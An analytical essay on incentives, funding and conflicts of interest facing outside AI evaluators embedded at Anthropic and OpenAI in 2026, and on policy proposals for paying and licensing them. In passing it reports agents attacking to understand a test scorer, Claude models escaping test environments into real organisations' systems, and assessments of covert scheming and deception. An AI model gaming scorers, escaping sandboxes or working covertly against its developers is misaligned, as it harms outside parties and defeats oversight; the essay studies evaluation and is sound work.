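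The skills that an evaluator asks for also affect what its staff will find. In its advertisement for people to run evaluations, METR requires strong software engineering, attention to detail and speed, including the ability to find the quick version of a task that gives most of the benefit. These skills suit someone who has to run many tests before a model's release date, but a search for unfamiliar flaws may need someone who keeps returning to an odd result after everyone else has moved on. METR also lists good communication with contacts at the labs as an advantage. That helps the work go smoothly, but someone who values good relations with those contacts may find it harder to give them bad news.

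Referrals are another way to learn about candidates. In December 2025, METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* posting offered $21,000 for a successful referral. A former colleague knows things a two-day trial can't reveal, such as whether the candidate cuts corners when nobody is checking. But people mostly refer people like themselves, and many of the people they know in this field work for AI developers. An evaluator recruited through a friend at OpenAI may later have to write a critical report about that friend's work.

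### Moves between evaluators and developers

People have moved in both directions between AI labs and outside evaluators, and not every named case suggests that these moves make evaluators lenient. Barnes told TIME that she left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop evaluations. She also said that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees and had expected to be more comfortable and effective outside it. If critics are the most likely to leave, evaluators will tend to recruit the lab staff least inclined to protect their old employer.

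The economist Tom Cunningham made the same move more recently. WIRED reported in December 2025 that he had left OpenAI after concluding that the company was becoming less willing to publish economic research with unwelcome findings, and METR now lists him among its technical staff. Such recruits know which records a developer keeps and whom to ask for them, which can raise the chance of finding a flaw in a short visit, but they may also have friends there or own shares in the company.

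Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak moved in the other direction, from evaluation organisations to an AI developer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper about overseeing AI systems by reading their written reasoning, lists them as joint first authors. At the time, Balesni worked for Apollo Research and Korbak for the UK AI Security Institute. Both later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in the autumn of 2026. CNBC reports that they believe the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive company information.

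Whichever account is right, both men seem to have kept dealing with outside evaluators after joining a developer. Former evaluators may therefore help their old colleagues get information, a possibility that the studies of rating analysts had no reason to consider. But the dismissals could make other former evaluators more careful about what they pass on.

A few prominent cases can't show how often job moves affect a report. Such moves are also more likely to become public when someone leaves in protest than when they take a better-paid job with a former client.

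### Unsold shares

Former lab employees often still own shares in the company they left. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators may recruit technical staff from AI companies, and that these people usually can't sell their shares until some time has passed. So the people who know a developer's systems best may be barred from evaluating that developer, even if they are willing to sell.

Suppose a former employee owns $3 million of a developer's shares and expects a report of a serious flaw to reduce their value by 2%. Publishing the report would cost her $60,000, so the silence condition counts that sum as part of her gain from keeping quiet. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the loss she must expect on exposure to be deterred from hiding the flaw rises by $60,000 / 0.05, or $1.2 million.

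Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer, such as shares, from evaluating that developer. Apollo also refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome. The first rule still lets Apollo hire former lab staff to work on other companies' models, so it wastes less expertise than a ban on hiring them would.

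But removing even a few people can leave a small organisation short of staff. Suppose an evaluator has 12 people who can run a difficult hacking test. Four own shares in OpenAI and three own shares in Anthropic, including one who owns shares in both. Eight can test OpenAI's models and nine can test Anthropic's, but only six can work on a report that covers both companies. This could realistically happen, because METR's 2026 risk assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together.

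Shares in a competitor may also bias an evaluator. Someone who owns Anthropic shares could profit if a harsh report on OpenAI drives its customers to Anthropic. A rule that covers only shares in the company under evaluation would let her work on that report. A strict view of independence suggests also excluding people who own shares in rivals, which would bar all six shareholders in the example from testing either company.

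If a former employee has to wait two years to sell her shares, her knowledge of the company's systems may be out of date by the time she is free of conflicts. Developers could help by letting staff who leave to become evaluators sell their shares immediately, at a price set by an outsider. The company would have to make the same offer regardless of what the person planned to investigate. Otherwise, it could use the sale to reward friendly evaluators.

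METR refuses donations from employees of the most advanced AI companies, or donations made at their direction. This protects its independence but rules out many of the people who best understand its work and can afford to fund it.

### Does low pay repel talent or select for commitment?

One view is that nonprofit and government evaluators lose the most capable people because they can't match a developer's total pay. The other is that lower pay attracts people who care about the work. In Besley and Ghatak's model, such people need smaller bonuses to work hard.

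METR's behaviour supports the first view. An employer using low pay as a filter would have little reason to raise its salary range by more than a tenth within months or to pay $21,000 for a referral. METR had trouble hiring even at salaries that few nonprofits pay. Herbst's typing experiment and the study of accounting firms' salaries also support this view.

The second view is more convincing for full-time evaluators than for part-time advisers, who may give up nothing by accepting a token fee. A researcher who turns down $600,000 a year in shares to join METR is less likely to soften a report in the hope of a lab job, because she could already have had one. This protection may weaken if she later needs more money, for example to buy a bigger house after having children.

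Commitment can also bias evaluators. People who join an evaluator because they fear that humanity will lose control of AI may be too ready to interpret an ambiguous result as a warning, and may search hard for signs of deception while neglecting duller problems, such as a model that gives poor medical advice. METR can answer that it has published results that please both sides. It is known for measuring the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and for a study in which AI tools slowed people down.

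Taking a well-paid evaluation job is still a financial sacrifice if developers also offer valuable shares. Someone who could work for a developer gives up a large sum to join METR, but its salaries are high enough that people with families to support can afford to work there. The UK institute's pay is low enough to exclude many of those people. On this evidence, the institute would probably gain more in skill than it would lose in commitment if it raised pay substantially, provided it kept testing candidates on real work.

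## Case reports from 2026: evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators desks, company computers and access to internal records. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. Both AI developers chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms with them, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

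The two sides argued over who would control the reports. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The anonymous sources may have had a stake in the outcome, but Reuters also saw an existing contract that requires an evaluator to get the developer's consent before publishing confidential information.

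### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Six METR employees have office space and company hardware at Anthropic. Reuters reports that they can see roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the models' internal design). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. It withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for rivals, but says it generally tries to share it after an internal review when the stakes justify doing so.

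Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly object to a cut without revealing the missing passage. Readers would know that something had been removed, but not whether it was a trade secret or the best evidence for a finding.

These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI a few months earlier. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. The legal team might only have been checking for secrets, but a communications team's job includes protecting the company's image.

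In May METR (2026) also published both the original and an updated version of its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see some of what changes during a review. Such reviews still depended on trust. After an earlier one, METR acknowledged that it had assumed Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not have held up against a developer who tried to game them. Evaluators with access to internal systems can check more of the answers themselves.

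METR's team may not have time to check much. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Others in the security industry welcomed the placement without this reservation, and nobody outside knows how much the team manages to read. But he is right that greater access gives evaluators more work as well as more evidence.

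Anthropic gives its other evaluators less. It is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge cuts |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterward. It told Reuters that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a working relationship. That is reasonable, but an evaluator on the first tier is then writing her report for the company that will decide whether to move her up a tier, which is a kind of client rent even if no money changes hands.

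In September Anthropic announced its other large placement, in which Accenture's Faculty would red-team the company's models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic is paying for this one directly, citing the work's "importance and urgency", but says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026) points out this contradiction in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic's openness about the arrangement doesn't weaken Faculty's incentive to please the company that pays it.

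According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That is about 14 times the $71 million that METR's donors committed over six months of 2026. If the money arrives, a commercial firm with a paying client will have far more capacity than METR, the best-known nonprofit.

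Accenture already had a good deal of business with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. If each of them brought in an extra $2,000 of profit a year by helping clients use Claude, Accenture would make an extra $60 million a year. A report that discouraged a tenth of those clients from using Claude would then cost Accenture $6 million a year, regardless of what it earned from the evaluation.

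Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The OpenAI partnership lets Accenture offer an alternative to customers who lose faith in Claude, but it also gives Accenture a reason to avoid alarming businesses about AI in general. Accenture would not meet the standard in an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

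### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. It had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI describes this earlier testing as open-ended and says the outsiders used their own methods. Depending on the task, the new assessors can also see some of the records and systems OpenAI's researchers use, including training data and source code.

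Apollo has the most detailed assignment. Six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims they will examine: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

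Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer mentions over lunch that her team ignored a warning, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, and Apollo can still use the engineer's remark to decide where to look, but OpenAI decides which first-hand accounts become evidence unless Apollo can establish the facts independently.

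Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

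Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace but does not pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

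Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about any such model. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. So if Transluce discovers that an internal model deceives its users, the chance of reporting can be high for the committee but zero for the public. The Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test and not in a released product, suggests how much the public could miss.

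METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and examine records of what the model did during training. OpenAI accepts that this assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, Mother Jones reports. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

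Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and it will publish some of its findings, though they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that money does not easily sway Goodfire, but a possible future offer is worth more than any evaluation fee.

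### The terms side by side

| Evaluator and developer | Payment from the developer | People and time | Access | Control over publication | Other business or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | None; METR takes no fee for assessments | Six staff | Roughly that of in-house risk teams | No veto; narrow cuts that METR can challenge | Earlier reviews; free use of models |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Yes, directly | Accenture supplies the staff | Still under discussion in September | Still under discussion in September | Joint business group; 30,000 staff trained on Claude |
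| Transluce at OpenAI | None; OpenAI covers computing | Six weeks; OpenAI approves each person | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Cuts for confidentiality; nothing on internal-only models | Larger assessment planned for 2027 |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Not confirmed | Six people, four months | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Cuts for confidentiality; staff remarks need confirmation | Sells tools for monitoring AI agents |
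| METR at OpenAI | None; METR takes no fee for assessments | Two assessments, one still provisional | Records of one large training run | Not confirmed | Earlier evaluations; free use of models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not confirmed | Researchers on site | Internals of models in training | Publishes some findings; OpenAI is the main audience | Reported takeover interest |

Accenture is the one evaluator that certainly receives money, and it also has the largest other business with its client. METR and Transluce take no money, but both depend on the developer for something they can't get elsewhere. Transluce will finish its first report before it gets the broader access it hopes for in 2027.

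Rules on conflicts of interest can serve either the developer or the reader. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for the placements. A cooling-off period, which temporarily bars someone who has finished one job from taking certain others, can protect trade secrets by keeping an evaluator from moving to a rival developer. It can also protect readers from a report written with a job offer in mind, by keeping the evaluator from joining the developer she has just assessed. Transluce's published terms mention conflicts of interest only as one of the grounds on which OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff.

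In the negotiations, the developers worried most about leaks. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic already keeps the METR team's work hidden even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

DeAngelo argues that an auditor with many clients is harder to sway. By that reasoning, a ban on working for two developers at once makes an evaluator easier to sway, because all of her business is at stake with one. Neither company has much reason to mention this drawback. Separate teams inside the same organisation, such as METR's, protect secrets without creating this dependence.

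These terms don't show how hard the evaluators work. Two developers and a handful of placements are also too few to show which terms produce better evaluations. If METR's reports on Anthropic turn out harsher than Apollo's on OpenAI, the cause could be the freedom to publish, the evaluators, the length of the placement or the models. Journalists hear mostly about arrangements that lead to disputes, so the incidents below can't show how often things go wrong.

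### Six days on the Hugging Face breach

The three investigators of the Hugging Face breach were unpaid. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, describes about 1,200 AI agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. If the three investigators had worked eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had about seven seconds per message or file, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the output of these analysis agents was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

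Like anyone who hires an evaluator, the investigators had a report but couldn't easily tell how carefully the material behind it had been searched, and checking would have taken the time they had hoped to save.

They did establish the main facts, including that about 700 of the agents joined the attack and that its main purpose seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked. A short investigation can find something that large but is much more likely to miss something rare. Suppose the effort model applies and a team would need 20 working days on average to find a particular problem.

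| Time on site | Chance of finding the problem |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 10% |
| 6 days | 26% |
| 6 weeks (30 working days) | 78% |
| 4 months (about 85 working days) | 99% |

The table probably overstates the value of longer stays, because a team may run out of ideas or never get access to the right records. Still, the difference between six days and six weeks is larger than most pay schemes could produce. The investigators earned no fee but could gain much in reputation, and OpenAI's invitation limited their effort.

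The number of incidents makes the time limit more serious. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as calling the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has not yet answered this in court. If each incident took the same three people six days, they would need 480 days, or about two working years, though many of the 80 may be minor. The lawsuit also gives OpenAI a new reason to be careful about what outsiders write down.

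### Tests that reached real companies

Evaluators must find dangerous behaviour without letting it do harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that should have been sealed off, and had then got into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had run tests with Irregular, an outside AI security firm. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the misconfigured tests went back to April and that a malicious software package made by one model ran on 15 systems.

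A client can't tell a badly sealed test from a well-sealed one until a model gets out, because both produce a score and a report. A contractor's clean record doesn't help much either. Suppose half of all contractors are careless, and that a careless contractor's test has a 5% chance of letting a model escape, while a careful contractor's test has no chance. After ten tests, about 60% of the careless contractors would still have no escapes, and a contractor with a clean record would have about a 37% chance of being careless.

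An escape also does not show who made the mistake. The developer supplies the model and often some of the tools, while the contractor may build the simulated network, and a security gap can remain because each thinks the other has closed it. METR is investigating the incidents, according to Tom's Guide.

The contractor's incentive to be careful is weak because the people at risk aren't party to the contract. If a test has a 5% risk of an escape that would cost a stranger's company $10 million, and the contractor expects to pay only $500,000 of that, it has no financial reason to spend more than $25,000 per test to remove the risk. Removing it would be worth up to $500,000 per test to everyone together. Full liability would give the contractor a reason to spend up to that amount, if it could afford to pay the damages.

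Clients can check this kind of care more easily than a search for flaws. A client could place a decoy server just outside the test environment that raises an alarm if contacted, or hire a second firm to try to break out before the model has a chance to. Unlike a review of the contractor's record, both checks can catch a problem before it causes harm.

Evaluators also have their own secrets to protect. On its website, METR disclosed two security incidents from 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models but nothing secret. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's systems. These incidents make it harder to dismiss the developers' fear of leaks as an excuse.

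### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third employee in early October. Balesni and Korbak blame their contact with outside evaluators, while OpenAI cites its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, OpenAI said in a post that it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. OpenAI announced the four placements about a month later.

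Korbak had been the technical contact for the people who investigated the Hugging Face breach, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*. If so, talking to evaluators was part of his job, and the dispute may be about the limits of that job. Both accounts could also be accurate, since an employee dismissed for giving an evaluator a document without permission has broken a company rule and has also lost his job over how he dealt with an evaluator. Without knowing what the men shared, outsiders can't judge whether the rule was sensible or whether OpenAI would have applied it the same way to anyone else.

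Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but such fear would be a natural response to three dismissals that nobody has fully explained, whoever is right about them.

A modest increase in employees' caution can make an evaluator less likely to learn about a flaw. Suppose five employees know about one, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to her. The chance that she hears about it from at least one of them is 83%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, hers falls to 41%, even though she works just as hard and publishes the same count of days and queries.

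Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risk of self-policing. He helps AI whistleblowers, so he probably hears from the people with the worst experiences. Even so, the complaint suggests a practical way to test any placement, which is to check whether an employee can talk to an evaluator without the employer finding out. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Apollo's arrangement is nearly the opposite, because Apollo must involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches its team.

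### METR's donors and its free access

METR is the only organisation with staff embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its independence matters more than any other evaluator's. The usual worry is that evaluators are paid by their clients, but METR accepts no payment from either company. The remaining worries are about its donors and its access.

Some critics conclude that METR isn't independent of Anthropic in any useful sense, because of its early funders' ties to the company. METR began as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the center. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic.

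METR's main safeguard is that it refuses donations from developers' employees. This covers staff better than investors, because someone can own a large share of a developer without working there. The old grants equal only about 2% of the $71 million recently committed to METR. It matters more who promised the $71 million and whether any of them own large stakes in Anthropic, because such a donor could make an evaluator more cautious without saying anything.

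METR's dependence on access is easier to document. Alongside *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its model evaluations since March 2023. At least 12 were partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Three had no company involvement, and all of those were of DeepSeek and Qwen models. If the American developers stopped cooperating, METR could still test their released models as any customer can, but it would lose the early access and internal records that make its work distinctive, and its donors' money can't replace those.

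METR's conduct so far doesn't suggest that it protects Anthropic. In November it published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own development, and the findings led to calls for new regulation. But METR's staff tend to worry about this kind of acceleration, so they had their own reasons to publicise it. A better test would be whether METR publishes a finding that embarrasses Anthropic and that METR's donors and staff have no particular wish to see published.

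### Apollo's investors and customers

Apollo, a public benefit corporation, is building tools to monitor AI agents, which OpenAI develops. Apollo is now also assessing, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect a model that secretly worked against the company.

Apollo's commercial interest could push that assessment either way. A verdict that OpenAI's monitoring is poor would help Apollo sell monitoring tools to other companies, while a mild verdict would please a possible customer and help Apollo get invited back. These incentives may roughly cancel out in a given case, but a reader can't tell whether they do, and neither depends on whether the monitoring works.

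Apollo Research has taken several steps to protect its mission. It keeps its product and research teams separate, and philanthropy still funds part of its research and governance work. When it left the nonprofit, it bought the intellectual property it needed at an outside valuer's price, so that donors' money would not enrich the new investors. It reserves a board seat for an independent "mission director" and gave that seat to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has publicly criticised OpenAI.

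The mission director holds one of three board seats. Apollo will add a second such seat if the board grows to six, so in both cases the other directors can outvote the mission's representatives two to one. Kokotajlo would at least know about a dispute and could resign over it, which would considerably damage Apollo's credibility. That is a safeguard against a scandal, but a weaker one against a report that is slightly too favorable, because a board would rarely see the draft.

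Apollo doesn't let people assess a developer whose shares they own, but that rule doesn't cover this problem because the shares in question are in Apollo itself. A promise not to sell monitoring tools to OpenAI for a year or two after the assessment would address more of the problem. Apollo would give up some revenue, and readers would have one less reason to question a favourable finding.

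## Laws, standards and funding proposals tested against the evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded evaluators and negotiated the terms in private. Legislators, researchers and evaluators have proposed other arrangements, which differ in who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and what they lose if they are wrong. Most aim to make evaluators report what they find, but fewer give them a reason to search hard or give anyone else a way to check whether they did.

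### Developers pay, under conflict-of-interest rules

Brundage and colleagues would let developers pay their auditors for now, under rules borrowed from accounting. The lead auditor, who takes responsibility for the whole audit, could own no direct shares in the developer. Auditors' pay could not depend on the result, and firms would have to keep auditing apart from consulting. People moving between auditors and developers, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Developers have the money to pay for audits, and they know which systems are new enough to need testing. Public companies also pay their own auditors, and Reynolds and Francis found that American accounting firms were, if anything, stricter with their most important clients.

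The rest of the team would only have to disclose their shares, because so many experts own shares that a complete ban could leave too few people to do the work. Someone who recently worked for the developer could also join as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. That keeps scarce expertise available, but if she is the only one who understands the biology tests, the lead auditor has to rely on her conclusions without being able to check them.

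Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client for a material share of revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of yearly fees. An auditor with equal-sized clients would need ten of them to meet the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit because so few companies build the most advanced models. But under the silence condition, even a client at the 10% limit could buy an evaluator's silence unless the chance of exposure was above 10%.

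A revenue limit would also fail to cover the ties in both of Anthropic's large placements. METR earns nothing from Anthropic but depends on it for access. Accenture is large enough that Anthropic could provide far less than 10% of its revenue, and only a rule on other business between auditors and the companies they audit could cover their partnership.

None of these rules makes an auditor search for flaws. Person B in the effort model, the skilled evaluator whose other clients pay him $400 an hour, could own no shares in the developer, have no other business with it and take a flat fee, and still do no work if nobody checked his hours. The ban on pay tied to results even rules out the bounty that got him to search unsupervised. That ban makes sense when the developer sets the terms, since it might prefer to pay for favorable findings. There is less reason to stop a charity or regulator from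 paying a bounty for flaws.

Brundage and colleagues accept that an auditor paid a fixed fee may still go easy on a client to win future work. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie would have AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the evaluators. They model it on Germany's TÜV inspection system, which began when over 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate.

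A $10 million contribution is a lot of money for a field this small. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of their four levels of assurance and $1 million or more at the second. The contribution could pay for up to ten second-level audits. It would also cover the base pay of about 25 people at the midpoint of METR's June salary range, which is as many as METR's whole technical staff. If several companies contributed, the fund would soon run short of evaluators, so it might do more good at first by training people than by commissioning more audits.

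The plan's main strength is that a developer could no longer reward a mild report with next year's contract. Auditors would have less to gain from pleasing the developer, though it could still offer them other rewards, such as a job or early access to models. In Gujarat, a package of changes that included paying auditors from a central pool reduced false reports.

But the fund would then be the evaluator's new client. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, bring together the founding members and provide the first money. A single company would lose its leverage over evaluators, but the companies together would keep it, because they could later stop contributing if they disliked the results. A compulsory levy, or a commitment to pay for five years regardless of the results, would weaken that leverage.

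A fund that pays flat fees can't see evaluators' effort any better than a developer can, but it would be better placed to check it. A developer may hire a particular evaluator once a year, while a fund that buys dozens of evaluations could compare how different evaluators do on the same task.

Koivula and Tlaie also want the fund to approve evaluation methods and to rotate assessors who have worked with one company for a set period. Rotation fits the evidence from factory audits, though each new assessor has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. Approving methods carries the risk that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. If the fund counts only tests on its list, assessors have less reason to look for problems those tests don't cover.

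### Government appointment or payment

Unlike a charity or an industry fund, a government can force a developer to admit an evaluator it dislikes. The government could employ evaluators itself, or appoint private ones and charge developers for them. Brundage and colleagues mention industry levies and funding pools run by regulators, but recommend no model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

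Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays. If a regulator picks the evaluator by lottery and fixes the fee, the developer can pay the bill without gaining much influence, because it can't hire a different one. If the government pays but the developer still chooses, lenient evaluators will keep winning work.

Employing testers on a government salary also solves part of the effort problem, because they have no other clients during working hours. In the effort model, this alone made person B search for all 20 hours. But he would have to accept the job, and the UK AI Security Institute's salaries would deter many people who earn as much as he does.

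Public testers may also face political pressure. Scholl points out that vaccines are a political issue despite the evidence that they are safe, and he sees no reason why AI tests would fare better. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome a report that delays a major release.

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would avoid some of these problems. Private auditors would still do the testing, but this body would inspect their work and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be a nonprofit that could pay more than the civil service, and its standards would take effect only after government approval. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controlled it.

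### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023 that governments set safety outcomes and license private bodies to check that developers achieve them. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, promotes a similar scheme that uses what it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers who opted in and were certified would get some protection from lawsuits.

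Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies, and that rules written in advance soon go out of date. Competing verifiers could keep improving their tests. Fathom argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that oversight now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

Scholl objects that verifiers would compete to be quick and cheap, and also notes that the two proposals differ in the penalties verifiers can impose. Hadfield and Clark would let a verifier penalize a developer, whereas under Fathom's version the verifier's only serious sanction is to refuse certification, which ends its income from that client. A verifier would find it much easier to be strict if it could fine a developer $1 million and still keep its business.

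Legal protection may also weaken the best argument for trusting paid evaluators, which is that a lenient evaluator's report is worthless because nobody believes it. If a court must accept any licensed verifier's certificate, the certificate is worth buying for the legal protection even if nobody believes it.

Connecticut's upcoming pilot allows the state to approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it (Weil 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). Based on McLennan and Park's model, limiting the number of verifiers could help keep them honest, because each would have more future income to lose. But with five, a developer could still shop around and publish only the most favorable report. The state could prevent this by making developers disclose every verifier they hire, including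 those whose reports they never use.

The proposed federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a stronger remedy. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of acceptable risk reduction, unless it showed that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to act. Nobody would have to prove that the IVO had been lazy or dishonest, so an innocent explanation would no longer be enough for it to keep its licence. This resembles Bova's "vigilant" payment, which an auditor keeps only if she doesn't miss unsafe behaviour.

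Careful verifiers could lose their licences under the rule too. Suppose half of all models have a serious flaw, a careful verifier misses 20% of them and a careless one misses 60%, and the government later discovers one miss in five. After 20 models, the careless verifier would have had a 71% chance of losing its licence, and the careful one 33%. If only a few verifiers were qualified, officials might hesitate to revoke any licence. Verifiers would also have a reason to list every conceivable weakness in case one turned out to matter, and the developer would have to work out which warnings were serious.

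Weil adds that judging when a verifier has been too lenient would require much of the expertise that the government was trying to buy from verifiers.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

Weil would replace the verifiers with insurers. Governments would require AI developers to carry insurance for harm to others, and insurers would assess the developers' safety, or hire evaluators to do it, before setting a price. An insurer that underestimated the risk would pay more in claims than it had planned for. Weil compares this with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Car insurers fund the institute, and they have to pay when a customer hits someone.

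An insurer can have far more to lose from a hidden flaw than the evaluator does. Suppose the flaw would do $500 million of damage if it caused harm and, as in the earlier example, there is a 20% chance that it causes harm that people notice and investigators trace to the model. The insurer then expects to pay $100 million. An evaluator with $5 million to lose faces only a 5% chance of exposure, because somebody also has to prove that she knew about the flaw. Her expected loss is $250,000. The insurer has to pay even if its evaluator was merely careless, so it has reason to want a harder search and a franker report.

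It would still have to hire people whose effort it can't see. But it would benefit from checking their work, whereas a developer that mainly wants a clean report would not.

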